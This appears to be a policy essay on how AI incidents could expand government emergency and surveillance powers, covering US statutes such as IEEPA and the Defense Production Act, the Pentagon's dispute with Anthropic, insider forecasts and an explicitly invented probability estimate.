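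One in six is a poor estimate of how often governments give up AI surveillance, because the researchers chose systems that fitted their definition of authoritarian AI. They looked for features that enable repression and left for later work the features that restrain it. They also examined most of their sources in the summer of 2025. Outside their sample, Austin, Texas, let its Flock programme end that June. In August, Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract after a state audit found that federal border agents had access to Illinois data.

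### How AI could leave the state too weak

AI could also leave a government less able to use the powers it keeps. Bullock and colleagues describe this as one of two ways a country can leave the "narrow corridor", an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*. A country stays in the corridor when state and society grow stronger together. It can leave toward a "despotic Leviathan" or toward an "absent Leviathan", a state that cannot protect people from each other.

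*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) graphs this, with the power of civil society on one axis and the power of the state on the other. An AI model scores each country from 0 to 10 for successive periods since 1789. In its account of Britain in the 1830s, newspapers, political unions and growing industrial towns made society stronger. The account also includes Acemoglu and Robinson's placement of Britain in the corridor at that time, so the model's scores are not an independent test of their theory.

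Emergency powers that expand surveillance need not end a free society if people's ability to resist abuse grows as well. In *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock and colleagues warn that if governments adopt AI too slowly, "bad actors can use AI to run circles around the government", while adopting it too fast and without safeguards could bring AI surveillance. They recommend technical safeguards, meaningful human oversight and rules that can adapt. Their case is theoretical, and they do not say which danger is more likely.

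Facial recognition works well on commuters and protesters but does nothing to stop a hacker in another country. A government that expanded it after a wave of AI-enabled crime could gain more control over ordinary people without gaining any more over the criminals.

Private companies add to this uncertainty. In *AI and Leviathan Part II*, Hammond argues that liberal countries leave invasive surveillance to competing private companies more than they prevent it. Flock is one such company. When Evanston ended its contract with Flock, the company removed cameras and then reinstalled them without permission, and the city had to order their removal again.

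A company can also refuse a government. In February 2026, Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Within hours, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said also ruled out domestic mass surveillance. A company's refusal could replace some of the discretion that officers lose to automation. But it depends on a few executives, and the government can look for another supplier or run an open model itself.

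AI could also help citizens and courts. Software that can read a million people's messages can also read 12 million search records and flag those that lack a proper reason. A small newspaper or a defence lawyer could then do work that once needed a large staff. I don't expect this to fully offset the government's advantage, because officials can still withhold records. The phone records programme, for example, stayed hidden for years because the evidence was secret, so faster reading would not have exposed it.

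Courts that use AI carelessly could become a weaker check. In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, and later explained that their staff had used AI to draft them.

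## What law allows after a major AI incident, and what forecasters expect

If hackers used AI to shut down banks or power plants across the United States, the president could respond the same day under existing law. Congress passed the four most important statutes before modern AI existed, the newest in 1977.

| Statute | What triggers it | What the president can then do | When the power ends |
|---|---|---|---|
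| National Emergencies Act (1976) | The president declares a national emergency | Use standby powers in other laws | After a year, unless the president renews the emergency |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, or IEEPA (1977) | An emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad | Freeze assets, block payments and trade | When the emergency ends |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | A finding that national defence requires it | Put government orders first, direct supplies, fund production, demand information | On a date set by Congress |
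| Section 706 of the Communications Act (1934) | For radio, a proclaimed national emergency. For wires, a proclaimed war or threat of war | Close communications facilities or take control of them | For wires, within six months after the war or threat ends. For radio, no fixed date |

### Easy to declare, hard to end

Congress originally gave itself the power to end a national emergency by a majority vote in both houses, without the president's signature. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, explains that the Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional in 1983. Congress now has to pass a resolution, which the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. So a president with the support of 34 senators can keep an emergency going. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's border emergency, and he vetoed both resolutions. Congress did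 end the Covid-19 emergency in 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

By Goitein's count, Trump declared nine national emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, while Biden declared 11 in four years. Goitein argues that almost all of the nine were ways around Congress on matters such as energy, tariffs and immigration. Diamond counts executive orders and proclamations that contain the word "emergency", excluding those under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In one year Trump issued roughly as many of these as any recent predecessor did in four or eight years. The word search is crude because it includes orders that merely mention an emergency and misses most troop deployments. But both counts show that emergency declarations have become much more common without a shock on the scale of the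 pandemic.

Diamond finds that nearly 100 of the standby powers have no real condition except the declaration itself. According to Goitein, some of the powers a declaration unlocks would let a president freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval or control transport within the country.

After an attack from abroad, the president might not need to declare a new emergency. In 2015 President Obama declared a national emergency over foreign hacking, and later presidents renewed it. The government has mostly used it to freeze the assets of hackers and the people who help them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department also relied on it to propose requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained large AI models that could help hackers.

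IEEPA does not let the president block personal messages or "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 federal judges blocked Trump's attempt to ban the video app TikTok, partly for this reason. A president who tried to stop Americans from downloading a Chinese AI model might face the same objection, though it is unclear whether a court would treat a model like a book.

Section 706 is the broadest of the four powers on paper and the least tested. During the Second World War the government used its powers over radio to take amateur operators off the air. No president has used the section to shut down the internet. Closing wired networks would require a proclaimed war or threat of war, but a government lawyer could argue that an ordinary national emergency is enough to close mobile phone networks, because they use radio. There is a practical reason to doubt that a president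 would order a shutdown, since it would also cut off the people trying to repair the damage.

In 2010 senators proposed a bill on the president's emergency powers over critical computer networks. Its sponsors said it would be narrower than section 706, but critics called it an "internet kill switch." The bill failed, and the older, broader power in section 706 stayed in force.

### What courts check and what they leave alone

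In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the global tariffs Trump had imposed under IEEPA. The act lists many things a president may do about a foreign threat, but as Goitein points out, imposing tariffs or taxes is not among them. The Court ruled on what the act allowed without deciding whether the trade deficits Trump had cited were a real emergency, a question judges often leave to politicians. By the time of the ruling, importers had been paying some of the tariffs for about a year.

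Judges look more closely at the facts when a law sets a factual condition, because a law that requires only a declaration gives them almost nothing to examine. Trump sent National Guard troops to Portland, Oregon, under a law that applies when the president cannot enforce federal law with regular forces. A judge he had appointed blocked the deployment and found that his claim to have met this condition was "simply untethered to facts". If an emergency law required proof that an attack had interrupted essential services, for example, a court could check that too.

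Diamond wants courts to take a "harder look" when a president repeatedly declares doubtful emergencies. Judges would hold hearings, demand documents and check for false pretexts. This could expose an invented threat, but it would work less well for an AI emergency if the evidence were classified or if only the AI companies understood it.

Bills introduced since 2019 would solve more of the problem by ending a national emergency after about 30 days unless Congress voted to continue it. The president could still act quickly, but to extend an emergency past the first month he would need a majority in both houses, rather than just over a third of one house to sustain his veto. Diamond thinks Congress missed its best chance for reform after Trump's first term, because Trump would almost certainly veto such a bill now. Even after winning the 2026 midterms, Democrats would need many Republican votes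 to override him.

### A Korean War law with new uses

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War so that the military could get enough steel and other supplies. Its definition of national defence now includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an attack on the power grid could justify using the act in peacetime.

The act's main powers have an end date, but renewing them takes little debate. They were due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date to December 11 with a single sentence, in a long list of extensions that ranged from grain inspection to a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks. The Congressional Record (2026) shows the same sentence in the bill the House considered on September 1. The bill, which also kept the government funded, passed the Senate 90–6 and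 the House 370–48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. It became law the next day. The votes are weak evidence of what legislators thought of the act, because defeating the bill would have risked a government shutdown.

Uses of the Defense Production Act have also spread well beyond weapons. In July 2025 Republicans in Congress set aside $1 billion for purchases under the act. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Energy Department has since announced up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants, up to $75 million for a coal export terminal, up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia, and $42 million for a gas pipeline that New York officials had opposed. These total up to $592 million. Officials announced the power line and pipeline funding in October alongside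 two Republican congressmen facing contested elections.

Trump declared an energy emergency on his first day back in office, and Diamond writes that this let him waive the act's usual limits on investing in industry. In January 2026 he extended the emergency for a year without giving further reasons. Meanwhile, his administration was obstructing wind power, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the country lacks energy. Supporters can answer that Congress voted for the money and that coal and gas plants can run when there is no wind. But if a president can keep an energy emergency in force for years and spend the money on favoured projects, a president could probably use an AI emergency in a similar way.

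### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The government has already threatened to use the act against an AI company, without an AI incident to prompt it. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he might invoke the act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. The dispute was over the contract's limits on using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had agreed to these limits, but in January Hegseth ordered that all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

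Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argues that the government's legal position would depend on what it demanded:

- Faster service: the government can require a company to fill its orders before anyone else's. It does this regularly, and the power is well established.
- The same model without the contract's limits: the government could argue that only the terms of sale would change. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of what it sells, and that the act does not clearly let the government order a product the company does not offer. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording slightly favours the government.
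- A retrained model without its built-in safeguards: this looks much more like a new product, so the government's case would be weaker. Anthropic could also argue that training a model is a form of expression and that the First Amendment protects it, which courts have not settled.

The tariff ruling would help a company that resisted, because judges are now more sceptical of officials who claim vast powers under vaguely worded laws. So would a precedent from 2016, when a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone. But the FBI relied on a general law about court orders, whereas the Defense Production Act explicitly lets the government compel companies.

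Even if Hegseth was wrong about the law, an uncertain threat of criminal penalties may be enough to make a company give in. Rozenshtein reports that other leading AI companies had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work. After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products. That was almost the opposite of forcing the company to supply them, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the military could not do without Claude.

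The dispute would probably have gone differently if it had come a week after a deadly AI-enabled attack. The Pentagon could have said it needed the model to find the attackers, and a judge might have hesitated to rule against it. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should write the rules for military AI in advance. That would also spare a court from improvising them during an emergency.

President Biden used a much milder part of the act in 2023 to make AI companies report on how they trained and tested their most powerful models. Republicans called this overreach, and Trump later revoked Biden's order. Reporting requirements give officials information without letting them run the company, so they are closer to added capacity than to Hegseth's threat.

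### What insiders and forecasters expect

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately rehearsing for a public and political backlash after a catastrophe. They think the catastrophe would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months of October 2026. OpenAI told Axios that its exercises cover a range of possibilities and do not treat any as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

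These insiders know things that outsiders don't, including what unreleased models can do. But "many insiders" doesn't specify a percentage, and those who expect trouble may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Insiders also have reasons to exaggerate, since the companies want to influence the laws that Congress would pass after a disaster.

It will be hard to judge in late 2027 whether the insiders Curi spoke to were right, because they did not define a "major event". Nobody can score their predictions the way they could score forecasts with a clear outcome and a probability. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. Someone who gave a 90 percent chance to an attack that never came would score 0.81, while someone who said 50 percent would score 0.25.

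Scored forecasts of emergency powers after an AI incident are scarce, and forecasters who give numbers have mostly studied other questions. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median "superforecaster", someone with an unusually good forecasting record, gave a 2 percent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median AI expert gave 12 percent. Those figures concern a far worse disaster than a banking outage, and they do not cover how governments would react.

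Company planners expect a reaction mainly against AI companies. Before the midterms, they assumed that the Democrats would win and move quickly to restrict AI. Some Democrats have proposed banning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or pausing the development of advanced AI. A bill to require a kill switch for advanced AI systems has support from both parties, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off every system. None of these proposals is mainly about monitoring the public. If the planners are right, the government would first gain more control over companies.

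The planners also expect obstacles. Many legislators do not understand AI well, and the economy depends heavily on spending on data centres. People can keep using the open models they have already downloaded, whatever Congress orders. But a Democratic aide told Curi that the parties had worked together during Covid-19 and the 2008 financial crisis, and might do so again.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about a race between American and Chinese AI developers. In one of its two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to move computing power from trailing American companies to the leading one. The act's wording might allow this, but the government has barely used the act's power to allocate supplies since the Korean War. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would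 be running some kind of project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028. In late 2026 that deadline had not passed, and private companies were still building the leading models.

A scenario can show that a sequence of events is possible and help officials find gaps in their plans, but it cannot show how likely the sequence is. A detailed story often seems more probable than it should, even though every extra detail is one more thing that has to happen.

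### How much power a government should have

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most far-reaching argument for central control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are harmless or have mixed effects, but one might be black, a technology that would by default destroy the civilization that invents it. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials, someone eventually would. Bostrom argues that surviving such a technology might require far better preventive policing and stronger global governance.

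Ordinary policing might not be enough. Suppose each of a million people has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 63 percent. If police prevented nine in ten of these catastrophes, the risk would fall to about 10 percent a year, but it would still reach 63 percent over a decade. To keep the ten-year risk near 10 percent, police would have to prevent 99 in 100, and it is hard to see how they could do that without watching nearly everyone.

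Bostrom does not claim that such a technology exists, and he warns that the surveillance could help a despot. The AI-enabled attacks of 2026 were not black balls, since Britain's cyber agency judged that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all of them. An AI model that helped amateurs make a pandemic virus would come much closer to being one. The argument therefore supports finding out which abilities are that dangerous more than it supports general surveillance now.

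The law professors Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos make a more modest case, that governments can use emergency powers well. For example, in March 2022 the European Union responded to the invasion of Ukraine by activating a 2001 law it had never used before. This gave millions of refugees the right to live and work in its member countries without going through the usual asylum process. The EU then extended the measure several times. Keeping an emergency measure in place does not always reduce freedom, and ending this one early would have harmed the people it protected. After an AI incident, a government could similarly use emergency powers to keep hospitals running or pay people whose bank accounts were frozen.

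Amodei would rather give the government new powers through ordinary law, before a disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading AI companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let big companies write rules that suit them. That suspicion is reasonable whenever the head of a leading company proposes regulation. But the plan would also bind Amodei's own company, Anthropic, and legislators could limit it to the few developers with the most powerful models.

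OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar proposal to the Senate in 2023, for an agency that would license the most powerful models. Licensing would let officials stop a dangerous project before it causes harm. It would also let them punish a company that has displeased the president, which no longer looks remote after the dispute with Anthropic. How officials used that power would depend largely on whether a company could appeal to a court and whether the agency answered to Congress as well as the president.

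Others go further and call for the government to take over the most advanced AI work. Aschenbrenner argued that no start-up could be trusted to keep superintelligence secure or to decide how to use it. The 2026 findings about encryption make his argument easier to understand, since a few private companies may have come close to breaking a system that the whole economy relies on. But a president who controlled the best models could use them for surveillance, and no private company would be in a position to refuse.

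A president probably could not take over the AI companies by decree. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Congress could do it by law, as it did with atomic energy in 1946, when it gave a civilian commission control of the field and created a joint committee of both houses to oversee the commission. Eight years later it let private companies own reactors under licence. So a government takeover can come with checks and be partly reversed, although software is much harder to monopolize than uranium.

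The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that AI calls for such drastic measures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and recommend making society more resilient, so that it can better withstand harm and recover from it. They warn that restricting AI to a few approved developers would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Resilience helps whether an attack comes from AI, a criminal gang or a foreign army. It would help little against a black ball, because a society cannot recover from something that destroys it. Their expectation of slow change has become harder to defend as AI has advanced through 2026, but the case for resilience measures such as backups and patched software does not depend on it.

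The legal scholar Kevin Frazier and the policy analyst Adam Thierer oppose using emergency powers early, and there is a good case for waiting. In the first days after an attack, officials may not know who did it, whether AI mattered, or whether the danger is continuing. A rule written then could easily target the wrong thing, and the president could keep it in force long after the mistake became clear. But if an attack spreads within hours, waiting for certainty could make it much worse. A narrow power that ends after 30 days would address both problems better than refusing to act or declaring an open-ended emergency.

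### An illustrative estimate

The numbers below are invented, and show only how the steps from an AI incident to lasting emergency powers combine over one year in a single country:

0.5 (a major incident) × 0.6 (the government treats it as an emergency) × 0.5 (it gains new powers) × 0.4 (it keeps them after the danger has passed) = 0.06

That is 6 percent for one year. If the risk were the same each year and independent of other years, the chance of at least one such sequence beginning within five years would be 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27 percent.

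The last number, the chance of keeping the powers, is probably the weakest, because some wartime controls disappeared within months while some surveillance lasted for decades. The five-year figure would fall to about 7 percent if that chance were 0.1 and rise to about 47 percent if it were 0.8.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. People who instead picture a typical incident at each step will usually get too low an answer. Suppose half of the incidents are severe, with chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 for the last three steps, and half are mild, with chances of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The averages are still 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, but the annual risk rises from 6 to about 11 percent because a severe incident makes every later step more likely. The five-year risk rises from 27 to 44 percent.

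The years are not independent either. If Congress passed a broad surveillance law after one incident, it would have less reason to pass another after the next one. The first attack might also lead banks and hospitals to improve their defences, or frighten the public so much that a smaller attack the next year would set off a stronger reaction. The risk may also rise each year as cheap models become better at hacking.

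We also do not know the true annual risk, and any error in our estimate would affect all five years. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be zero or 12 percent. The average is still 6 percent, but the chance of at least one such sequence in five years is about 24 percent rather than 27. Several in a row become more likely, because a 12 percent risk would apply every year.

The chain also leaves out the president's existing powers. If the government had an 80 percent chance of using an existing emergency power once it treated an incident as an emergency, the annual probability of that would be 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24 percent. Over five independent years, it would be about 75 percent. A president is therefore much more likely to use an existing power after an AI incident than to gain and keep a new one. Neither calculation covers the threat against Anthropic, because it followed no incident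 and the government never issued an order.
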